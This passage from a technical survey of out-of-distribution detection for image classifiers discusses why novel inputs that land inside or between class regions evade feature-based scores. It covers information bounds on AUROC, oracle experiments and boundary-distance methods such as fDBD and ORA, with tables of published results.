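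In general anomaly detection, which need not involve a classifier, *ADBench* (2022) distinguishes local, global, clustered and dependency anomalies. Local anomalies deviate from their neighbourhood. Dependency anomalies have plausible values in every feature but break the relationships between features, much like inputs in the empty corner of a box monitor. *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection* (2026) built versions of three of these types. For the local type, it took one class as normal and treated misclassified inputs in that class's region as anomalies. These were substantially harder for the compared methods to detect than the other two types, which is consistent with the failure of every score at A and B.

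An input's position usually cannot be determined from a detector's score. In the worked example, the points $(8,0)$ and C are both at a squared distance of 16 from their nearest class, although one lies beyond a class and the other lies between two. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found the same ambiguity in CIFAR-10 classifiers. Mahalanobis, energy and a third score all separated ID inputs well from several kinds of OOD input, but the scores of the different OOD kinds overlapped heavily. Identifying the kind of OOD input from these scores was much less accurate than separating ID from OOD, even with a network trained to identify the kind.

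## Novel inputs inside a class region

Points A and B in the worked example lie inside a class region, and all four detectors miss them. A trained network can map novel-class inputs there because its training loss depends only on how well it separates the known classes. If a difference between a novel class and a known one doesn't also help tell the known classes apart, the features may not reflect it.

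### Why the features can lose the difference

In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli (2022) counts bits to argue that a classifier could drop nearly all the information in an image without losing accuracy. Naming one of $k$ classes takes at most $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ bits, so two bits are enough for three classes, and an image holds far more information than its label.

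Cross-entropy neither rewards the network for keeping the extra information nor directly penalizes it for doing so. In *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection*, Dietterich (2021), who advised Garrepalli, remarks that detection from a classifier's outputs "should not work" and yet works fairly well. Better classifiers also tend to be better detectors, and he had no theory of why. One possibility he raises is that the gradients of a very large network fade as its training loss approaches zero, which could leave unneeded information in place.

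Li, Lu and colleagues give a simple example of the loss in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. Fur and ears are enough to distinguish cats from trucks, but dogs have them too, and the training data didn't require the network to learn how the two animals differ. In a plot of the first two principal components, the dog features almost entirely overlapped the cat features. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

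A two-dimensional plot can hide differences in the remaining dimensions, so the AUROC is better evidence. But it shows only that dogs lay about as close to a class mean as ID images did. Dog features could still have differed from cat features in a way that the Mahalanobis distance doesn't weight heavily.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic or Covariate?*, tested the role of the training labels more directly. They trained one ResNet-18 on 100 dog breeds from ImageNet as separate classes. For a second network, they merged those breeds into a single "dog" class and added 99 non-dog classes. They then tested how well each network could distinguish images of the 100 familiar breeds from images of 26 new ones.

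| Score | Breeds trained as separate classes | Breeds merged into "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| Energy | 0.749 | 0.515 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.754 | 0.484 |
| kNN | 0.741 | 0.500 |

*AUROC for telling new dog breeds from familiar ones, averaged over three random choices of classes.*

Detectors using the second network could still tell new kinds of object from its 99 non-dog classes, with an AUROC of 0.824 for softmax probability and 0.774 for kNN. The network had learned to separate kinds of object but not dog breeds. In t-SNE plots, most of the new breeds fell between the familiar ones in the first network, whereas all the dogs clustered together in the second.

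Long and colleagues also give a proof for a simplified case, a linear classifier trained on round Gaussian classes. They call the directions in which the class means differ the semantic space, and the remaining directions the covariate space. The trained classifier has zero weight on every covariate direction, so two classes that differ only in those directions produce identical distributions of outputs. The proof assumes balanced classes and a particular relation between the signs of the weights and the data. In a four-dimensional simulation with two semantic directions, the trained weights had magnitudes of about 1.19 along the semantic directions and at most about 0.003 along the other two.

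The theorem covers only logit-based scores. In the simulation, a distance-based score could still have detected a shift in the two ignored directions, because the features were the four input numbers. In a deep network, the encoder can remove the difference before $z$ is computed. The kNN result of 0.500 suggests that this happened to the merged breeds, or at least that any remaining difference was too small to affect distances.

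The same reasoning applies to differences in the type of image. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves under an idealised model of training that a classifier trained on a single domain, such as medical images, discards all information about the domain. The paper reports an FPR95 of 53% on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training images. A detector with no information would miss 95% of the digits, so real networks evidently lose less than the theorem implies.

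### Near the centre, elsewhere in the region, and mixed images

A novel input near a class centre has the features of a typical member of that class, while one elsewhere in the region resembles a less typical member. Suppose the features of a known class form a round Gaussian cloud with unit variance in two dimensions, and those of a novel class form an identical cloud whose centre is a distance $d$ away. A score based on distance from the known class's centre then separates the two classes with

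$$\text{AUROC} = 1-\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-d^2/4}$$

At $d=0$ the clouds coincide and no score beats 0.5. At $d=1$ the novel class is off-centre but still largely inside the class region, and the distance score reaches 0.611. Someone who knew the direction of the novel class could measure position along it and reach 0.760. The distance score treats all directions alike, so it doesn't use all the available signal.

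If the novel inputs instead formed a tight cluster exactly at the known class's centre, the distance score would rank them all as more familiar than any ID input, giving an AUROC of zero. Someone who knew about the cluster could easily catch it by flagging everything within a tiny circle around the centre. Being inside a class region therefore doesn't by itself make an input undetectable, but someone with only ID data would have no reason to suspect the centre.

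Scores below chance do occur in practice. Garrepalli applied the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, to the features of ordinary classifiers. Its AUROC was 0.443 on CIFAR-10 and 0.441 on CIFAR-100, so novel-class images looked slightly more typical than ID images. We would expect this if many novel-class images landed in dense parts of the feature space, but Garrepalli did not measure their positions.

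A detector may miss a novel object when a familiar one is in the same image. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) describes Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, according to which scores such as the maximum logit reflect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of novel ones. A photograph of a cat beside an unknown animal still contains the cat's features, so its "cat" logit can stay high. If the network has no features for the unknown animal, the image may land in the cat region. If it has some, the image may shift to one side of that region while the logit stays high. Dietterich and Guyer also found that partly hiding a familiar object can trigger a false alarm.

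Here the label "cat" is correct for one of the two objects, so whether the out-of-distribution detector should flag the input depends on the application. A wildlife survey that must count every species would need it flagged. Object detectors avoid part of the problem because they draw a box around each object and classify the boxes separately.

People can also deliberately alter novel inputs so that they look familiar to a detector, as Enevoldsen and colleagues confirmed.

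### The limit on scores computed from the features

If novel and ID inputs have similar features, no detector that uses those features can separate them well. The total variation distance $V$ makes "similar" precise. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the ID and OOD feature distributions assign to any one region $A$ of the feature space:

$$V=\max_A \big|P_{\text{ID}}(z\in A)-P_{\text{OOD}}(z\in A)\big|$$

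$V$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

The argument assumes that the score is a fixed function of $z$. This is true of logit-based, distance-based and residual scores, but not of methods such as ODIN that alter the input. Each threshold on such a score defines a region of feature space where the detector accepts inputs. The share of ID inputs it accepts, $T$, can therefore exceed the share of OOD inputs it accepts, $F$, by at most $V$.

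This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, which states that applying a fixed function to two distributions can't move them further apart. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) uses it to bound how well a stock-ranking model's uncertainty can reveal a change in market conditions. The same proof shows that if the two distributions are identical, every score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

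AUROC is the area under the curve of $T$ plotted against $F$. Since $T$ can't exceed $F+V$ or 1,

$$\text{AUROC}\;\leq\;\int_0^1 \min(F+V,\,1)\,dF \;=\; \frac12+V-\frac{V^2}{2}$$

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the same expression for the AUROC of the best possible detector of machine-written text. The expression is actually an upper bound, which a detector reaches only if the two distributions coincide except for a portion of size $V$ in each that lies outside the other. The best detector's AUROC is always at least $(1+V)/2$, because its ROC curve is concave and passes through a point where $T-F=V$.

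| $V$ | AUROC of the best possible detector | OOD inputs missed when 95% of ID inputs pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.550 to 0.595 | At least 85% |
| 0.3 | 0.650 to 0.755 | At least 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.750 to 0.875 | At least 45% |
| 0.9 | 0.950 to 0.995 | At least 5% |

The limit also holds for any combination of scores computed from $z$, and even for a detector trained on examples of the OOD inputs. It doesn't apply to detectors that use the image or an earlier layer.

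Whether $V$ is small is an empirical question, with a different answer for each network and each kind of OOD input. A detector's failure can't settle it. Solving the inequality for $V$ gives

$$V \geq 1-\sqrt{2(1-\text{AUROC})}$$

so an observed AUROC sets a minimum for $V$ but no maximum. For the dogs, 0.537 implies only that $V$ is at least 0.04, up to sampling error.

$V$ could be large even if the dogs' features were distributed exactly like those of cats. Suppose the three ID classes are equally common and their regions don't overlap. Someone who knew that dogs fall in the cat region could flag everything there, though this would also reject every real cat. Dogs would then rank as more novel than every airplane and truck and would tie with the cats, for an AUROC of $\frac23+\frac13\cdot\frac12$, or about 0.833.

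With $K$ classes the corresponding AUROC is $1-\frac{1}{2K}$, which is 0.9995 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A high AUROC over all ID inputs therefore doesn't prove that novel inputs lie outside the class regions. A stricter test would compare each novel input only with ID inputs with the same predicted class.

### Two oracle experiments

An oracle detector is a classifier trained on the features of both ID and OOD inputs. It is not a practical detector, because it needs labelled examples of the OOD inputs it is supposed to detect, but it can test whether the features contain enough information to tell the two apart. Success shows that they do, while failure is weaker evidence that they don't, because a different kind of classifier might have succeeded.

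Garrepalli trained ResNet-34 classifiers on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and on 80 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, treating the rest as novel. Garrepalli then trained an oracle, a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, to tell known from novel classes using the classifiers' features. For comparison, Garrepalli also trained networks on all the classes and fitted an oracle to their features. The difference in performance between the two oracles estimates how much the features lose when the novel classes are missing from training.

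| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit, the best ordinary score | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Oracle on the classifier's features | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| Oracle on features trained with all classes | 0.987 | 0.809 |

*AUROC for telling novel-class images from images of known classes.*

On CIFAR-10, the features held much more information than the maximum logit used, but less than the same architecture could have learned. The first oracle implies a minimum $V$ of about 0.56. If each of the four novel classes had exactly matched a different known class, the best possible AUROC would have been only 0.667, so the features must have kept some differences. However, an AUROC of 0.905 would still be possible if all four novel classes fell in the region of a single known class, though that is unlikely.

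The CIFAR-100 result fits the explanation from training less well. Including the novel classes in training raised the oracle's AUROC by only 0.020, so their absence can't account for most of the shortfall from a perfect score. These networks classified only about 56% of known-class images correctly, which suggests their features were generally weak. An oracle that also had to classify the known classes did slightly better, at 0.803. Garrepalli suggests that with more known classes, a novel class is more likely to share features with one of them.

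Garrepalli also trained networks to both classify and reconstruct the input image, which favours keeping more information in the features. The oracle's AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.905 to 0.983, but the maximum logit's rose only from 0.776 to 0.787. Dietterich cautions that the balance between the two training goals was tuned on labelled test data. Even so, the comparison suggests that extra information in the features helps little if the score doesn't use it.

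Li and colleagues ran a larger oracle study on ImageNet with two ResNets and two vision transformers. For each network, they trained a linear classifier, the oracle, to separate ImageNet features from those of an OOD dataset, and tested it on held-out images. The OOD datasets were textures, photographs of plants and animals (iNaturalist), and ImageNet-OOD, which contains images from a larger version of ImageNet, drawn only from classes that don't overlap with the usual 1,000. On the harder datasets, the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups.

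They call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 the irreducible error of the features. That term is too strong for a linear oracle, which can only use differences along a single direction. Dietterich, summarizing Garrepalli's study, writes that the information in the features is "not easily available (e.g., to linear models)". If the same is true on ImageNet, a more flexible oracle would have a smaller error.

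Both studies found that classifier features keep more information about novelty than ordinary scores use, but not enough for perfect detection. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found the same gap between oracles and ordinary detectors on another set of benchmarks. The exact amounts of information can't be compared, because the studies used different networks, datasets and oracles. Comparing them would require running both oracles on the same features.

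Garrepalli treats the gap between the oracle and the best ordinary score as room for improvement and recommends work on better scores. But Li and colleagues think much of the gap can't be closed, because the feature directions that reveal one kind of OOD input often don't reveal another.

*Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) supports part of this pessimism. Suppose an old score ranks input $x$ as more familiar than $y$, but a new score ranks $x$ no higher than $y$. If $x$ is the only ID input and $y$ the only OOD input, the AUROC drops from 1 to 0.5 or 0. Therefore, no change of ranking can improve detection for every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions.

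Distributions with a single input each are artificial, so the theorem doesn't rule out a score that does better on the OOD inputs people actually encounter. But Wang and Xiao observed a practical version of the problem. They moved features towards the class regions before scoring them, expecting this to help ID features more. One such rule improved AUROC on held-out validation data but lowered it on the target benchmarks.

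Some apparent overlap comes from errors in the test data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* describes a benchmark whose OOD set included a class the network had been trained on. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326, well below chance, to 0.911. A very low AUROC is therefore a reason to check that the novel class was absent from the training data before attributing the result to the features.

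### Earlier layers and richer features

The limit on feature-based scores depends on which layer the features come from. Since $z$ is computed from the activations of earlier layers, the data-processing inequality implies that $V$ is at least as large in those layers as in $z$, and at least as large in the image as in those layers. Earlier layers may therefore still contain a difference that the final layers have erased.

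*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) builds on this idea by defining a network's task boundary as the point where the layers built only for the ID classes begin. It recommends reading the features just before that point. In Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, these features come from the last stage of the general-purpose image network at its base.

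But a larger $V$ doesn't guarantee better detection. Early layers also respond to lighting, background and other things that vary within the ID data. The same paper notes that a distance to ID statistics dilutes evidence found in only a few directions, whereas a classifier trained on OOD examples can pick those directions out. Moving to an earlier layer can therefore recover lost information that an ordinary detector still can't use.

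Pretraining on more varied data can also preserve the difference, since it trains the network to make distinctions that the ID classes alone don't require. In Li and colleagues' tests, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, maximum softmax probability missed 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD images on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The same score missed 56.2% on the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels on internet-scale data. The linear oracle still had an error of more than 5% on that model's features.

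Such gains are hard to interpret when the pretraining data include the novel classes. Li and colleagues found that detection on ImageNet-OOD improved sharply for networks pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, from which the ImageNet-OOD images come, while ID accuracy barely changed. The encoder had already been trained on these classes, and they were new only to the final classifier. This helps a user who expects to meet similar objects, but it is little evidence of how the network would handle something that was also absent from its pretraining data.

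### When a missed input needs no alarm

An OOD input that lands in a class region isn't always a problem. A blurred photograph of a dog may land in the dog region because the classifier is robust to blur, and that robustness also makes the blur hard to detect.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) proposes judging detectors by whether they catch the classifier's errors. It defines a model's scope as the inputs the model classifies correctly, and calls the detection of all other inputs out-of-model-scope detection. Under this definition, a detector doesn't need to flag the blurred dog if the classifier gets it right, but it must always flag an input from a novel class, because none of the available labels can be correct.

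Detecting OOD inputs differs substantially from detecting misclassified ones. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images, a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. An OOD detector that flagged every image at factor 2 would reject about four correctly classified images for every misclassified one.

A perfect OOD detector would also miss the classifier's errors on ID images. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector using the true ID and OOD labels. In more than half of their 18 experiments with novel classes, it missed over 7% of the classifier's errors. All of these were misclassified ID images, some of which may be inherently ambiguous.

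In the dog-breed experiment, whether a missed input counts as a failure depends on the labels. A network with a single "dog" class is right to label an unfamiliar breed "dog", so its chance-level AUROC on new breeds is not a failure by Guérin and colleagues' standard. Long and colleagues similarly propose that benchmarks count a class as OOD only if it differs from the known classes in the semantic space. But this would also exclude the dogs that Li and colleagues' network confuses with cats, if the two really share the same features in that network. Those dogs get a wrong label whether or not a benchmark counts them, so detectability is a poor test of whether an input matters.

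Inputs with changed appearance can also be mislabeled even when they fall inside a class region. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simulated radar images of ten kinds of target, with heavy noise added. They applied a kNN detector set to flag about 1% of the training distribution.

For one network, the detector flagged 92.0% of the simulated images without added noise, yet the network classified 91.7% of the flagged images correctly. For another network, the detector accepted 939 of 1,345 real radar images as familiar, and the network misclassified 23.7% of them. That network misclassified 47.8% of the real images the detector flagged, so the detector was still somewhat informative on real images.

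Failing to detect a correctly classified input is therefore an error if the detector is meant to warn that conditions have changed, but not if it is meant to block wrong answers. The warning matters because the classifier can get one brightened image right and still get most images at that brightness wrong. Failing to detect a novel-class input in a class region is an error for both purposes.

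## Novel inputs in the gaps between classes

A novel input that shares some features with one known class and some with another may land between their regions. The classifier's prediction is then likely to be uncertain, so softmax confidence is best suited to catching novel inputs in this position. But ID inputs also land between classes when the classes overlap, and their predictions are just as uncertain. An uncertain prediction is therefore evidence of novelty only if few ID inputs lie near the boundary.

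### Empty gaps and overlapping classes

Suppose two equally common classes have feature densities $f_1(z)$ and $f_2(z)$, and the classifier has learned the true class probabilities. The softmax probability of class 1 and the overall density of ID features are then

$$p_1(z)=\frac{f_1(z)}{f_1(z)+f_2(z)}, \qquad f(z)=\frac{f_1(z)+f_2(z)}{2}$$

Dividing both class densities by 1,000 makes ID features 1,000 times rarer at $z$ but leaves $p_1$ unchanged. On the boundary the two densities are equal, so $p_1$ is 0.5 whether ID features are common or rare there. Entropy and other scores computed from the softmax probabilities are also the same in both cases.

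Suppose the feature is a single number and both classes are Gaussian with unit variance. The classes overlap if their centres are at 1 and −1, and are well separated if the centres are at 4 and −4.

| | Centres at ±1 | Centres at ±4 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence at the midpoint | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ID density at the midpoint, relative to a class centre | 1.07 | 0.0007 |
| Squared distance from the midpoint to the nearest class centre | 1 | 16 |
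| Share of ID inputs with confidence below 0.9 | 52% | 0.009% |

A class-wise Mahalanobis detector that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs would accept the midpoint between the overlapping classes and flag the midpoint between the separated ones. So density and distance can distinguish the two cases, although both are harder to estimate in hundreds of dimensions than in one.

Suppose 1% of all inputs are novel and every novel input lands close enough to the boundary to have a confidence below 0.9. About 99% of the inputs below that threshold are novel if the classes are well separated, but only about 2% are if the classes overlap, and the rest are ordinary inputs that are hard to label. Distance doesn't help detect novel inputs that land in the overlap, because ID features surround them.

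A single Gaussian fitted to all classes can miss novel inputs that fall in the gap between two class centres, as at point C of the worked example. Its accepted region is convex, so if it accepts both centres, it also accepts every point on the straight line between them. Moving the classes further apart doesn't help, because the fitted variance grows with the gap. With centres at $\pm m$, the overall variance is $1+m^2$, so the squared distance is $m^2/(1+m^2)$ at each class centre, which is always less than 1, and zero at the midpoint. The same problem affects any detector with a convex accepted region, such as a single box around all the training features. Kamoi and Kobayashi's success with one Gaussian therefore suggests that many of their house-number images fell outside the gaps.

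### The distance to a decision boundary

Formally, the boundary distance of Liu and Qin, the shortest step that makes the head predict a rival class $c$, is

$$D(z,c)=\inf\{\lVert z-z'\rVert : \text{the head predicts } c \text{ at } z'\}$$

For the head to predict $c$ at $z'$, the logit of $c$ must exceed all $K-1$ others. Liu and Qin keep only the condition that it exceeds the logit of the currently predicted class $\hat c$. The points that meet this one condition form a half-space, which contains the whole decision region of $c$, so the half-space can't be further away than the region. The lead of $\hat c$ over $c$ falls fastest when $z$ moves against $w_{\hat c}-w_c$, and each unit step in that direction reduces it by $\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_c\rVert$. This gives the lower bound

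$$D(z,c)\;\geq\; b_c(z)=\frac{\ell_{\hat c}-\ell_c}{\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_c\rVert}$$

The bound is exact for the class with the smallest $b_c$. Along the straight path from $z$ to that class's boundary with $\hat c$, no other class overtakes $\hat c$ before the end, because that would require a step at least as long. The path therefore ends on the edge of the nearest class's decision region.

For a more distant rival class, the bound is exact only if no third class has a higher logit at the end of the path. Suppose the feature is a single number $z$ and three classes have logits $0$, $z-1$ and $2z-3$. At $z=0$ the head predicts class 1. The formula gives a distance of 1 to class 2, which is correct. It gives 1.5 to class 3, which is too short, because class 2 has the highest logit at $z=1.5$ and class 3 doesn't catch up with it until $z=2$.

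Errors this large seem to be rare in trained networks. Liu and Qin measured their error of under 1.5% by comparing the formula with an iterative search for a feature vector that the head assigns to the target class. Any vector the search finds gives an upper bound on the distance. The search took about a second per image and class, while the formula added no measurable time to the 0.53 milliseconds it takes to classify a CIFAR-10 image.

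### ID features tend to lie further from the boundaries

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, Liu and Qin found that ID features tend to lie further from the decision boundaries than OOD features do, although the two distributions overlap. Some of this overlap occurs because boundary distances grow with distance from the training mean $\mu_0$. Liu and Qin explain this growth with a model in which the classes are round Gaussian clouds arranged symmetrically around the mean. In this model, all the boundaries pass through the mean, so doubling $z-\mu_0$ doubles the distance from the feature $z$ to every boundary.

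Comparing features at equal distance from the mean removes this effect. On a sphere around the mean, moving away from a class centre brings a point closer to a boundary. Liu and Qin prove that, over a range of radii, points within two standard deviations of a class centre are on average further from the nearest boundary than the other points on the sphere. The proof assumes that OOD features lie outside these dense regions, so it does not cover novel inputs inside a class region.

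They also give an argument from information theory. Let $x$ be the distance from the mean and $y$ the distance to the boundaries, with density $f$ for ID inputs and $g$ for OOD inputs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how different two distributions are. The divergence for the pair $(x,y)$ equals the divergence for $x$ plus the divergence for $y$ given $x$, and the same is true with $x$ and $y$ exchanged. If $x$ has the same distribution for ID and OOD inputs, its own divergence is zero, which leaves

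$$D_{\text{KL}}(f_y\,\Vert\,g_y)\;\leq\;D_{\text{KL}}(f_{y|x}\,\Vert\,g_{y|x})$$

So comparing $y$ at a fixed $x$ separates the two groups at least as well as comparing $y$ alone. The division in the fDBD score approximates this fixed-$x$ comparison. Liu and Qin tested the numerator, the denominator and their ratio as separate scores on an ImageNet ResNet-50.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
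|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training mean | 0.478 | 0.586 | 0.590 | 0.419 |
| Average distance to the boundaries | 0.905 | 0.856 | 0.831 | 0.868 |
| fDBD, the ratio | 0.937 | 0.870 | 0.843 | 0.921 |

*AUROC by OOD test set. SUN and Places contain photographs of scenes.*

The distance from the mean is nearly useless by itself, yet dividing by it helps on every test set, most of all on textures.

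However, division makes the fDBD score in the symmetric model depend only on the direction of $z$ from the mean. A point in the gap, a tenth of the way from the mean to a class centre, therefore gets the same score as the centre. fDBD can still catch inputs that lie between the directions of different classes. With ten classes in this model, the midpoint between two class centres scores 0.50, compared with 0.75 at a centre.

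### Results on CIFAR-10

Liu and Qin's main CIFAR-10 experiment used a ResNet-18 with 94.2% accuracy.

| Score | House numbers | iSUN | Places365 | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 59.5 | 54.6 | 62.6 | 66.5 | 60.8 |
| ODIN | 61.7 | 15.1 | 41.5 | 52.6 | 42.7 |
| Energy | 54.0 | 27.5 | 42.8 | 55.2 | 44.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 16.8 | 7.6 | 85.9 | 35.2 | 36.4 |
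| kNN | 27.9 | 24.7 | 44.6 | 37.6 | 33.7 |
| ViM | 25.4 | 30.5 | 47.4 | 25.7 | 32.2 |
| fDBD | 22.6 | 24.0 | 46.6 | 31.2 | 31.1 |

*Percentage of OOD images missed when the detector accepts 95% of ID images.*

fDBD has the best average without being the best on any test set. Its advantage over softmax confidence is large, but it beats ViM by only about one percentage point. On a DenseNet, kNN was slightly better on average, missing 18.3% to fDBD's 18.5%. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, fDBD missed 51.2% on average and kNN 54.0%, but kNN missed far fewer textures (11.8% against 37.5%).

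An input can have a low fDBD score without being in a gap between classes. Features near the origin can also be close to the boundaries, and moving features parallel to the boundaries, away from the training mean, lowers the score by increasing its denominator.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, Diers and Pigorsch (2022) made a t-SNE plot of a CIFAR-10 classifier's softmax outputs, in which photographs of food and house numbers fell between the ten class clusters. They caution that t-SNE doesn't preserve the overall layout. Also, any uncertain prediction lies between the confident ones in softmax space, wherever its feature vector lies. The plot therefore confirms that the predictions were uncertain, but it can't show whether the features were in an empty gap.

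Diers and Pigorsch also applied an isolation forest, a general-purpose outlier detector, to the softmax outputs. Its average AUROC over six OOD test sets was 0.92 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.89 for softmax confidence, but on CIFAR-100 it was much worse, at 0.71 compared with 0.86. They attribute its successes to well-defined class clusters. The CIFAR-100 classifier misclassified 15% of its test images, compared with 3% for the CIFAR-10 classifier, so its clusters were probably less distinct.

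### Later tests of boundary-based detectors

Demirel, Fumero and Locatello (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles*, argue that dividing by the distance from the mean introduces noise. They consider the triangle formed by the training mean, the feature vector and its projection onto a boundary. By the law of sines, the fDBD term for that boundary is

$$\frac{b_c(z)}{\lVert z-\mu_0\rVert}=\frac{\sin\theta}{\sin\alpha}$$

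where $\theta$ is the angle at the mean and $\alpha$ the angle at the projection. On CIFAR-10, $\sin\alpha$ was similar for ID images and textures, so they drop it and use $\theta$ alone. Their score, ORA, is the largest $\theta$ over all rival classes.

Across nine ImageNet models, ORA missed 38.3% of OOD images on average, fDBD 43.9% and softmax confidence 54.8%. Three detectors that don't use boundaries also did slightly better than fDBD. Mahalanobis++ missed 42.6%, and two scores based on cosine similarity to the class centres missed 41.5% and 43.0%. On the harder near-OOD test sets, no method was clearly best.

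Demirel and colleagues also tested their detector with the angle to the nearest boundary, the average angle, and the angle to the furthest boundary. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, it missed 79.2% of OOD images with the smallest angle, 32.8% with the average and 25.0% with the largest. On CIFAR-10 it missed 32.0%, 11.8% and 11.0%. Liu and Qin likewise found that fDBD improved as they averaged over more boundaries. If OOD inputs stood out mainly by being close to the nearest boundary, the smallest angle would be expected to work best. A likely explanation is that many ID images are close to one similar class, such as another dog breed, but far from most others. Distance to the nearest boundary would then reflect overlap between known classes more than novelty.

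Other recent tests give a mixed picture:

- Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores. On a convolutional network, fDBD was often among the best for mid- and far-OOD images, while energy and maximum logit led for near-OOD. On fine-tuned vision transformers, residual and reconstruction scores were stronger.
- *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports a 9.9% lower average FPR95 than fDBD on a DenseNet and a 19.6% lower one on a WideResNet. It argues that fDBD depends on well-separated class clusters.
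- *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) replaces the formula with a search for a changed input or feature vector that actually crosses into a chosen class. Its results support the finding that ID features lie further from the boundaries.
- *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) adapts fDBD to language models by treating each possible next token as a class. The features of hallucinated answers lay closer to the boundaries.

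The language-model result may reflect overlap more than novelty, since several next tokens are often acceptable.

### Uncertainty about the label and uncertainty about novelty

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty (doubt about which known class is correct) from OOD uncertainty (doubt about whether the input comes from the training distribution). Logit-based scores measure label uncertainty and are used as a proxy for OOD uncertainty. The proxy fails when an in-distribution input is ambiguous or when the classifier is confident about an OOD input.

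Li and colleagues tested ambiguous ID inputs using ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given more than one label. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, for instance, could have any of three labels. The classifiers were much less certain about these images than about ImageNet images in general. Logit-based scores separated the ambiguous images from the novel-class images of ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

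Classifiers can make confident predictions on OOD inputs. A small network trained to distinguish automobiles from trucks classified dogs as trucks, with almost the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks. An ImageNet classifier was similarly confident about many images in the "striped" category of a texture dataset, and every logit-based score tested performed near chance on that category. Across 14 ImageNet models and three OOD datasets, softmax confidence missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images.

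The language example is harder to interpret. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had 96.3% accuracy on its own test data, and softmax confidence missed 95.6% of examples from a second dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same task with sentences from image captions, so the model may have classified many of the missed examples correctly.

One way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty within the classifier is to use Bayesian methods, which compare predictions from many settings of the network's weights that fit the training data. The uncertainty is aleatoric if all the settings make two labels equally likely, as in an overlap between classes, and epistemic if different settings favor different labels, as should ideally happen in an empty gap.

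Li and colleagues object that more ID data narrows the range of weights that fit, so with unlimited data the epistemic uncertainty would disappear even for inputs that are still novel. When they fitted a Bayesian final layer to ResNet-18 features of airplanes, dogs and trucks, its OOD detection worsened as the training set grew, approaching that of an ordinary classifier. The objection doesn't apply in the same way to density, because an empty gap stays empty however many ID features one collects, and more data makes it easier to establish that the gap is empty.

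### What newer scores gained on ImageNet-OOD

If ambiguous in-distribution inputs cause false alarms, a score that accepts more of them can have a higher AUROC without being better at recognizing new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) found that this accounted for the gains of the maximum logit and energy scores over softmax confidence on its dataset.

ImageNet-OOD contains 31,807 images in 637 classes. To keep differences in appearance small, the researchers drew the images from the same larger collection as ImageNet. They removed categories that contain or belong to an ImageNet class, then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people could distinguish from those in ImageNet. For example, they excluded "viola" because its images are almost indistinguishable from those of "violin".

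On OpenImage-O, an older test set, the maximum logit had an average AUROC of 0.879 over 13 convolutional networks, compared with 0.846 for softmax confidence. The difference was smaller on ImageNet-OOD, where the maximum logit scored 0.805 and softmax confidence scored 0.798. ViM's lead of 0.043 on OpenImage-O disappeared on ImageNet-OOD.

To find the source of the remaining gain, Yang and colleagues divided the ID images into those the classifier labelled correctly and those it misclassified. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

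$$\text{AUROC}=a\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}}+(1-a)\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{misclassified}}$$

| Score | Correct ID against OOD | Misclassified ID against OOD | Correct against misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.869 | 0.547 | 0.864 |
| Maximum logit | 0.863 | 0.618 | 0.777 |
| Energy | 0.854 | 0.624 | 0.762 |

*AUROC on ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD.*

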